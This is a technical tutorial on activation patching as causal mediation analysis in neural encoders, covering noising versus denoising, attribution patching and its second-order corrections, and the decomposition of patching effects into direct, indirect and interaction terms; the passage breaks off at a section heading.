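# Activation patching and path-specific causal mediation in neural encoders: direct, indirect and layer-by-layer effects

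## Neural encoders as causal graphs

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry the effect of an input on an output. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those computed on a different input, and measures how the output changes. With a language model, the experimenter might take an internal state from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. The example comes from *PatchLens* (2026), which treats the method as an application of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and how much goes around it.

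An encoder is a network, or the first part of one, that turns an input into an internal representation, a list of numbers used in later computation. An encoder may have one route from input to output or thousands, and the same patching experiment can mean quite different things in the two cases.

### A fully connected encoder

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. In a fully connected network, every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next.

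Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, studied an encoder of this kind. It takes in one row of a table (a person's census record, say, or the chemistry of a wine) and passes it through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. "Hidden" only means that the layer sits between input and output. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

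h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃)

μ = W₄h₃ + b₄

Each line uses only the result of the line before it. The input x appears in the first equation and nowhere else.

The last quantity, μ, is the latent mean. This encoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution over the compressed ("latent") space, rather than to a single point. It computes the distribution's ten means and ten variances from h₃. The other half of the model, the decoder, receives a random draw from this distribution, which *Representation Learning* (2019) writes as z = μ + σε, where σ is the standard deviation and ε is random noise.

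The draw is a poor measure of causal effects because it is noisy. If σ is 0.5 in all ten dimensions, two draws for the same input typically lie about 2.2 apart, and this noise would hide a patch that moved the mean by 0.3 unless the experimenter averaged over many draws. The same input always gives the same μ, so any shift in μ must come from the intervention. Roy and colleagues therefore measure an effect as the distance between μ with the patch and μ without it.

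The drawback of this choice is that a patch that changed only the variances would appear to have no effect. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compared random draws, the mean alone, and the mean together with the standard deviation as representations of an input, found differences of at most 1.5%, and chose the mean. But that comparison measured how useful the representations are, not how a patch affects them.

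### A transformer encoder

The second architecture is the transformer encoder, of which the language model BERT is a well-known example. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own vector. The layers come in blocks, and a block adds to these vectors instead of replacing them. What makes this possible is the skip connection, a link that carries a block's input past the block and adds it to whatever the block has computed. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector of token i after layer l as

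hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where a comes from attention and m from a small fully connected network, the MLP, which handles each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Once a layer has added something, it stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. (Normalization steps, which rescale the vectors and which the equation above leaves out, complicate this additive picture somewhat.)

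Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens in the text, forms a weighted average of their transformed vectors, and adds a projection of the result to that token's stream. The heads in one layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. Meng and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues describe models that generate text, where a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In an encoder like BERT, every token can attend to every other, so information also flows from later tokens to earlier ones, but the rest of the arithmetic is much the same.

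If each layer is treated as a single node, the fully connected encoder has one route from the first vector to the last. Skip connections add routes because a signal can go through each block or around it. An encoder with twelve blocks therefore has 2¹² = 4,096 routes, even without distinguishing between heads or tokens.

### The computation as a causal model

Counting routes already treats the network as a diagram of causes and effects. The standard formal version of such a diagram is the structural causal model, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines in a form suited to networks. A model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model and follow a probability distribution, and endogenous variables, each computed from other variables by a deterministic function. An arrow runs from one variable to another whenever the first is an input to the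 second's function.

A neural network fits this definition without any approximation. The input is exogenous, the activations and the output are endogenous, and the functions are the layers themselves. The fully connected encoder becomes the chain

X → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → μ

To include the random draw z, McGrath and colleagues make the noise ε another exogenous variable with its own arrow into z. They treat the network's computation as a causal model of the network's own output, and consider whether the network has learned anything about causes in the world a separate, open question.

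The researcher must still choose what counts as a variable. Each of the 256 units in the first hidden layer could be a node, or the whole layer could be one node. Meng and colleagues represent a transformer as a grid with one node for every token at every layer. McGrath and colleagues use whole attention and MLP layers, and say that this is probably too coarse to capture everything of interest. The choice affects what an experiment can show. In a transformer encoder, information can bypass a single token's layer-6 state through the other tokens, but it cannot bypass the layer-6 states of all the tokens together, because everything later is computed from them.

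An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant. To intervene on H₂ in the chain above, the experimenter throws away the 128 numbers that the second layer would have computed and puts 128 chosen numbers in their place. The arrow from H₁ to H₂ disappears, while H₃ and μ still follow from their usual functions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a hard intervention. The constant could be zero, or an average over many inputs. In activation patching, in the sense used here, it is the value that the same variable takes on another input. (Usage varies, and Geiger and colleagues point out that some authors apply the term to a wider range of interventions.)

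Let a and a′ be two inputs to the network, Y its output, and M a mediator, meaning a part of the network between the input and the output.

- Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of ordinary runs on the two inputs.
- M(a′) is the value the mediator takes when the input is a′.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the input is a but an intervention holds the mediator at the value it would have had under a′.

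Suppose a network takes one number x as input and has a single block with a skip connection. The block computes M = 2 × max(0, x − 1), and the output is Y = x + M. For a = 3, the block gives 4 and the output is 7. For a′ = 1, the block gives 0 and the output is 1. The mixed quantity Y(a, M(a′)) is 3 + 0 = 3, which neither ordinary run produces. The opposite mixture, Y(a′, M(a)), is 1 + 4 = 5. Without the skip connection, Y = M, so Y(a, M(a′)) is 0, which is now also the value of Y(a′), and the input a has no effect. In the same way, fixing an entire layer of the chain-shaped encoder leaves the input with no effect on the output.

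Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, uses a variant of this notation, g(e(x), e⊥(x)), where the output is a function of the mediator e(x) and all the other components e⊥(x). This agrees with Y(a, M(a′)) as long as the other components exclude anything downstream of the mediator. Downstream components change when the mediator changes, so we cannot assign them to either input in advance.

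### Why this is easier than medicine, and harder

Mediation analysis developed around questions about people. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The question is how much of the drug's overall effect comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

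In the notation above, part of the answer depends on Y(a, M(a′)), the health of a patient who takes the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Nobody can observe this in a trial, because once a patient has taken the drug, there is no way to find out how much aspirin they would have taken otherwise. This is an instance of what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. They get around it by making assumptions about groups of similar patients, and some of those assumptions can't be tested with any data.

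The problem does not arise with a network, because the experimenter can run it on a′, record M, run it again on a with the recorded value inserted, and read off the answer. McGrath and colleagues list other advantages: the causal model is fully known, every variable can be read at once, and long chains of interventions take very little time. Hidden common causes, the usual worry in observational studies, do not confound the results either, because the experimenter sets the input. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where researchers cannot measure or manipulate the small-scale variables nearly as precisely.

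Nobody knows in advance what a given hidden unit in a network represents, or whether it represents anything. Aspirin, by contrast, was a sensible mediator to ask about because everyone knew what it was before the trial began. McGrath and colleagues note that painstaking work sometimes suggests a meaning for a neuron or a cluster of neurons, but that the right unit of analysis remains unclear. Geiger and colleagues say that in one sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and functions account for everything it does. But those facts don't amount to an explanation that a person can follow. A patching experiment can therefore give an exact measurement of a variable that nobody can interpret.

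### From path diagrams to layer-by-layer effects

The idea of splitting an effect among paths is about a century old. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright used path diagrams to separate the influences of heredity, development and environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Psychologists took up mediation widely after 1986, when Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a step-by-step procedure based on linear regression. But linear methods are of limited use for neural networks. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Pearl in 2001, provided the definitions that carried over. They defined direct and indirect effects through counterfactual quantities like Y(a, M(a′)), which do not require linear functions.

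Vig and colleagues brought these definitions to language models in 2020. In the conference version of their work, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, they argued that earlier methods could show that a network's internal states contained a piece of information but not that the network used it. Their test case was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the figures became 31.5% and 2.4%. They then treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators of this change and similar ones. On one set of sentences about pronouns, intervening on ten of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. They worked mostly on models that generate text, but they also found the same patterns, more weakly, in BERT and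 two related models.

Meng and colleagues followed in 2022 with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject of a factual sentence and then restores one internal state at a time to see whether the correct answer returns. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederived the usual patching estimate from mediation analysis and found that it mixes a component's own effect with interactions between that component and others.

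In March 2026, Roy and colleagues applied patching to the fully connected encoder described above. They call the change in output after patching a layer that layer's "compound" effect. They subtract the next layer's compound effect to get what they call the layer's "direct" contribution, which is not the same as the direct effect in mediation analysis. They prove that the direct contributions add up to the first layer's compound effect. The proof takes one line because the sum telescopes, meaning that the middle terms cancel.

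The successive differences between the numbers 2, 5 and 9 are 5 − 2 = 3 and 9 − 5 = 4. They add up to 7, which equals 9 − 2, because the 5 is added once and subtracted once. The middle number never affects the sum. With 100 in place of 5, the differences are 98 and −91, and the sum is still 7.

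## How activation patching is done

The numbers in Roy and colleagues' telescoping sum come from patching experiments, so their meaning depends on what the experimenter replaced, what value they put in its place, and how they measured the change.

### The procedure

A patching experiment uses two inputs. The experimenter takes activations from the network's run on the source input and inserts them while the network processes the target input.

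1. Run the network on the source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the target input without changing anything, and record the output.
3. Run it on the target input again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the stored value. Everything downstream of that activation recomputes as usual.
4. Compare this output with the one from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other activation of interest, starting each time from the unmodified network.

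In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used the procedure to trace information about a name through GPT-2 Small. The source sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model continues with "Mary". In the target sentence, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test case. Nanda replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second-clause name, the one word that differs between the sentences, switched the answer. After layers 7 and 8, only a patch at the final word did. The information about which name is repeated therefore moves from one position to the other in those layers, apparently without passing through the words between. The experiment doesn't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name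 comes next in both sentences.

The inputs determine what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps to locate the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence helps to locate the parts that represent the language. Patching a component that behaves the same on both inputs has no effect, even if the component is important to the model's output.

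### Denoising and noising

Usually the clean input, a, produces the behaviour under study and the corrupted input, a′, does not. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, which gives Y(a′, M(a)), and tests whether the clean value of M is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, which gives Y(a, M(a′)), and tests whether the clean value of M is necessary to keep the behaviour.

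These tests can disagree completely. Suppose that two units, A and B, are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one, so that the output is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone then gives the following outputs:

| Circuit | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: nothing restored | 0 AND 1 = 0: behaviour lost |
| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: behaviour restored | 0 OR 1 = 1: nothing lost |

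Patching B gives the same results. An experimenter who only denoised, one unit at a time, would miss both units of the AND circuit, and one who only noised would miss both units of the OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that both structures can occur in real transformers: a later attention head may depend on an earlier one, and some heads are redundant backups for others. (The gap between the denoising and noising results is an interaction term, which the next section defines.)

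Denoising a component also restores the effects of earlier components on its value. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted input consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", since its clean value already reflects both words and the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast, shows that the neuron, the head and both word embeddings all matter. So a successful denoising patch late in a network is not evidence that the earlier components are unimportant. In the fully connected encoder, denoising any whole layer restores the entire output.

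Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity, partly because a noising patch can break a behaviour for uninteresting reasons, such as giving the later layers values they never normally receive (discussed in its own section below). That seems right for a single positive result, but the AND circuit is a good reason to run both noising and denoising patches in a search that must not miss anything.

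### What to replace

An experimenter can overwrite anything from a single hidden unit to a whole layer. In a transformer, the usual choices are the residual stream at one token or the output of one attention layer, MLP layer, head or neuron. In a convolutional image encoder, the natural unit is often a channel, which is the output of one learned filter at every position in the image.

A feature need not line up with any single unit, so experimenters sometimes replace a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch is

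h_patched = h_target + [(h_source − h_target) · v] v

This sets the activation's component along v to its value in the source run and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If a layer of three units has target values (1, 0, 2) and source values (3, 4, 2), replacing the first unit gives (3, 0, 2). Replacing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (4, 3, 2), in which the first unit has a value it had in neither run. The first two units now add up to 7, as in the source, but still differ by 1, as in the target.

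Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, moving to finer ones, and only then patching the connections between individual components. Coarse patches take fewer runs and can catch effects that need several pieces of information at once. In Nanda's example, a fact about Bill Gates, patching only the token "Bill" or only the token "Gates" works badly, but patching the residual stream a few layers later can carry over the person's identity in one piece. But a coarse patch mixes features together, so a successful patch of the whole residual stream at a token doesn't show which of its many features made the difference.

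### Measuring the change in the output

For an encoder whose output is a vector, the simplest measure is the length of the shift,

‖μ_patched − μ_target‖

which is what Roy and colleagues use. It discards the direction of the shift. If the target mean is (0, 0) and the source mean is (3, 4), a patch that moves the output to (5, 0) produces a shift of length 5, exactly the distance between the two ordinary runs. The result is nevertheless about 4.5 away from the source.

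With language models, most experimenters compare logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In the IOI example the measure is

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. Probabilities are far from linear. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even worse for exploring, because it doesn't reflect a component's effect unless that effect pushes the right answer over the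 threshold.

Logit differences can also mislead. When the clean and corrupted prompts mirror each other, as they do here, the difference runs from −x to x. Nanda observes that setting all the logits to zero would bring it to 0, which looks like half of the behaviour restored, even though the model now has no preference for any token, so it is worth looking at the individual logits as well.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares entire output distributions. If P is the distribution in a reference run and Q the distribution in the patched run, it is

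KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

summed over all tokens t. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it counts any departure from the reference, including changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

KL divergence would also fill a gap in the study of variational encoders, where the shift in μ misses any change in the variances. For two Gaussians in one dimension it is

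KL = log(σ_Q/σ_P) + [σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_Q²) − ½

and with independent latent dimensions the terms add up. A patch that doubled all ten standard deviations from 0.5 to 1 and left the mean alone would produce a shift of 0 in μ but a divergence of about 3.2 from the unpatched run.

To compare results across prompts, experimenters often rescale a measure m by the difference between the two ordinary runs:

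score = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the measure, and 1 means it moved the measure to its source value. In the skip-connection example from the previous section, denoising the block gives a score of (5 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 0.67. The score has no upper or lower limit. When the two ordinary runs give nearly the same output, dividing by the tiny difference makes the score unstable.

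A component can score 1 even when other components also have large effects. Suppose the output is A + B − C. All three components are 0 on the target input, while on the source input A is 6 and B and C are both 4, so the output goes from 0 to 6. Patching A alone gives 6, a score of 1. Patching B alone scores 0.67 and patching C alone scores −0.67, but these effects cancel when B and C change together. Holding C at 0 in the source run would give an output of 10.

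In IOI and some other tasks, researchers have found attention heads that consistently push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an analysis can appear to recover the full behaviour when it has found only half of the helpful components and left out all the harmful ones. They call the problem unsolved but mention KL divergence as a partial remedy because it penalises deviations in either direction.

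### The cost of patching everything

Testing N activations on one pair of inputs takes N + 2 forward passes: one source run, one ordinary target run, and a patched run for each activation. The three hidden layers of the fully connected encoder have 448 units, so testing every unit takes 450 runs of a very small network. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and needs 146 runs. Patching each token position separately multiplies the number of patched runs by the length of the prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt needs 120,000 patches. For neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of patches at 2.7 billion on a 1,024-token prompt. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies these counts by the number of pairs.

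Nanda's attribution patching avoids most of these runs by assuming that the network is locally linear. Let h be an activation in the target run, δ = h_source − h_target the change that a patch would make, and m(h) the output measure as a function of that activation, with the target input fixed and later layers free to respond. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = m(h + δ) − m(h)

A Taylor expansion around h gives

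m(h + δ) = m(h) + ∇m(h) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇m is the gradient, which lists the slope of m with respect to each number in h, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

Δ ≈ ∇m(h) · δ

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for all activations in a single backward pass. Two forward passes give every δ, and each estimate then takes only a few multiplications and additions. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so in the GPT-2 XL example exact patching takes about 30,000 times as much compute as this method.

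### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate uses the slope at the starting point, so it fails when the slope changes along the way. This is common with attention weights. If only one attention score s varies, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves s from −6 to 2. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881, a change of 0.878. The slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 45 times too small. For a patch from 2 to −6, the estimate is −0.84, close to the true change of −0.878. The same pair of inputs can therefore give a good estimate for noising and a very poor one for denoising, or the reverse.

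Kramár and colleagues fix this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads adds less compute than two forward passes.

They also describe a failure caused by cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9 is an error of only 10%, but it shrinks the total to 0.1, so the component looks unimportant. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation, so the average is no longer close to zero. The two changes together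 form the method AtP\*.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Their test assumes that the estimates are used to rank components and that the top-ranked ones are then patched exactly. Exact patching reveals which of these were overestimated, but a component that was underestimated may never be patched. They did not examine how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

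The approximation is also less reliable for large patches. In Nanda's IOI experiments it worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the first MLP layer and the full residual stream. This is partly because normalization rescales a vector to a standard length. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction has no effect after this step, so the gradient-based estimate leaves out any part of δ that points along the existing vector. The omission causes little error when the patch makes a small change in an unrelated direction, but a large error when it replaces the vector. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, which are few enough to test exactly.

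### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching's estimated effect sizes by comparing them with exact patching. They used models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion, and Greater-Than, where the model must continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names and the others by replacing one token with a random one. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct next token.

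They attribute most of the error to the term that the linear estimate drops, ½ δᵀHδ, which captures the curvature of the whole path from the patched activation to the output. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was a poor proxy for this path curvature. Across three models, the two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature raised the error above 750%.

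The proper correction adds the missing term:

Δ ≈ ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H would be enormous for a large activation, but it never has to be computed in full, because differentiating the scalar ∇m · δ with respect to h gives the vector Hδ with one more backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and apply the formula again at each one, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the attention example above, the true change was 0.878. The linear estimate was 0.02, one second-order step gives 0.10, and five steps give 0.92.

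The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
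| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On IOI, the five-step correction removes most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual completion, errors stay above 40% in both Gemma models after five steps, so something other than starting-point curvature must be causing them. The correction works better for the median head, where one step reduces the error by 72% to 90% across four models, but experimenters usually want to know about the heads with the largest effects.

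One of those heads, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, detects repeated tokens and has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose relative error exceeded 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Computing the score already requires the one-step correction, which is its numerator, so the score is mainly useful for choosing components for the multi-step version or exact patching.

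In Zhang and Wang's comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for the new one-step correction. I would not rely on the AtP\* figure, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original.

In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed the methods on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Their results cast more doubt on whether the five-step correction saves time. On IOI, applying it to 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds because they could run many patches in one batch. The correction lowered the total error only from 1.47% to 1.31% of the summed effects.

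Their alternative relies on the linear estimates often erring in the same direction on a single prompt. They patch 64 representative neurons exactly, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all the other neurons by that amount. They then run another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the error to 0.95% in under three seconds per layer. Reusing corrections from one set of prompts on another is riskier. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on IOI.

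For the fully connected encoder with ReLU units, the second-order correction would add nothing, because each coordinate of μ is a piecewise linear function of the earlier activations and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The linear estimate goes wrong when a patch switches a unit on or off. If a unit's input moves from −1 to 2, its output rises by 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The length of the shift in μ also has no gradient at the unpatched run, where the shift is zero, so an experimenter would have to estimate each coordinate separately and then compute the length. With only 448 hidden units to test, exact patching is easier.

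## Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Exact patching removes the approximation error, but denoising and noising can still give different numbers for the same component, as they did for the AND and OR circuits. Both numbers are correct because they measure different effects of the component, and mediation analysis defines each effect.

### Four runs and five effects

With one mediator and one pair of inputs, there are four runs to compare.

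| | Mediator value from a′ | Mediator value from a |
|---|---|---|
| Input a′ | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Input a | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a) |

The top left and bottom right cells are ordinary runs, because giving the mediator the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The top right cell is the denoised run and the bottom left cell is the noised run. Each effect is the difference between two cells:

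- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′). The input changes and everything responds.
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Only the mediator changes, in a corrupted run. Denoising measures this.
- Total indirect effect: TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). Only the mediator changes, in a clean run. Noising measures this.
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). The input changes while the mediator keeps its corrupted value.
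- Total direct effect: TDE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)). The input changes while the mediator keeps its clean value.

Pure effects start from the corrupted run, and total effects end at the clean run. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the chosen mediator. If the mediator is a single attention head, a direct effect can still pass through every other head in the network.

In the earlier skip-connection example, where Y = x + M, a = 3 and a′ = 1, the four outputs were 1, 5, 3 and 7. The total effect is 6, both indirect effects are 4, and both direct effects are 2. The pure and total versions of each effect are equal because the network adds the block's output to the input.

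*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains why indirect effects were harder to define than direct ones. A researcher can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator fixed, but no variable can be held fixed to block only the direct route. Pearl's solution was to leave the cause unchanged and give the mediator the value it would have had if the cause had changed. In the drug-and-aspirin example, the pure indirect effect is the change in patients who don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The pure direct effect is the change in patients who get the drug but keep to their old aspirin intake. A manufacturer considering removing the drug's headache side effect would want to know the pure direct effect, because it predicts whether the drug would still work.

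To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher picks any value of the mediator and holds it there. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at an ordinary dose, the controlled direct effect is not zero. Setting an activation to zero on both inputs and comparing the outputs measures a controlled direct effect.

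### How the effects add up

Adding and subtracting the noised output splits the total effect in two:

TE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] = TIE + PDE

Doing the same with the denoised output gives a different split:

TE = [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))] + [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)] = TDE + PIE

These are telescoping sums with a single middle term. They correspond to two ways of turning the corrupted run into the clean one. In TIE + PDE, everything except the mediator changes first, then the mediator changes. TDE + PIE reverses this order.

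Each sum combines one pure effect with one total effect. Adding the two pure effects leaves a remainder, the interaction:

INT = TE − PIE − PDE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

It follows that

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

TIE = PIE + INT

TDE = PDE + INT

The interaction is therefore the difference between the noising and denoising effects, which is how much the mediator's effect grows when the rest of the network changes from its corrupted state to its clean one.

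Epidemiologists call this quantity the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four terms. Epidemiologists often use a four-way split, in which the pure direct effect is the sum of a controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction". The reference interaction is zero if the researcher fixes the mediator at M(a′), the value patching uses, so three terms are enough here.

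Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" reverses the sign of the total effect and turns PIE into −TIE, but leaves INT unchanged. For an AND circuit, switching both units on gives TE = 1 and INT = 1, while switching both off gives TE = −1 and INT = 1. A positive interaction therefore means that the parts reinforce each other only when the total effect is also positive.

The sums also depend on computing each effect by ordinary subtraction. For the encoder's latent mean μ, they hold for each coordinate but not for the lengths of the shifts. If the indirect effect moves μ by (3, 0), the direct effect moves it by (0, 4), and there is no interaction, the total shift is (3, 4). Its length is 5, but the lengths of the two separate shifts add up to 7. Computing INT from the lengths would therefore give −2 instead of 0.

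### Two worked examples

Let m be the mediator and b the bypass, meaning everything else that carries the input's effect. Both are 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one.

| | Y = m + b + 2mb | Y = max(m, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a′), with m = 0 and b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)), with m = 1 and b = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)), with m = 0 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a), with m = 1 and b = 1 | 4 | 1 |
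| TE | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| PIE | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| PDE | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| INT | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| TIE | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| TDE | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If Y = m + b + 2mb, and the mediator m and the bypass b each go from 0 to 1, changing either one alone raises Y by 1. Changing both raises Y by 4, because the interaction adds 2. A two-term sum includes the interaction in either the indirect or the direct effect, so the total is 3 + 1 either way. The three-term sum lists the interaction separately, as 1 + 1 + 2. Adding the total indirect and total direct effects gives 6, because each includes the interaction.

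The function max(m, b) is the OR circuit. Either input alone produces the whole output, so the pure effects add up to 2, twice the total effect. The interaction of −1 removes this double counting.

Experimenters often want to know what share of an effect passes through a component. The rescaled score from the previous section equals PIE/TE for denoising and TIE/TE for noising. For m + b + 2mb, denoising gives a share of 25% and noising gives 75%, while for max(m, b) they give 100% and 0%. Further measurement can't determine which share is correct, because the two differ in whether they count the interaction as part of the mediator's effect.

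### One name for two effects

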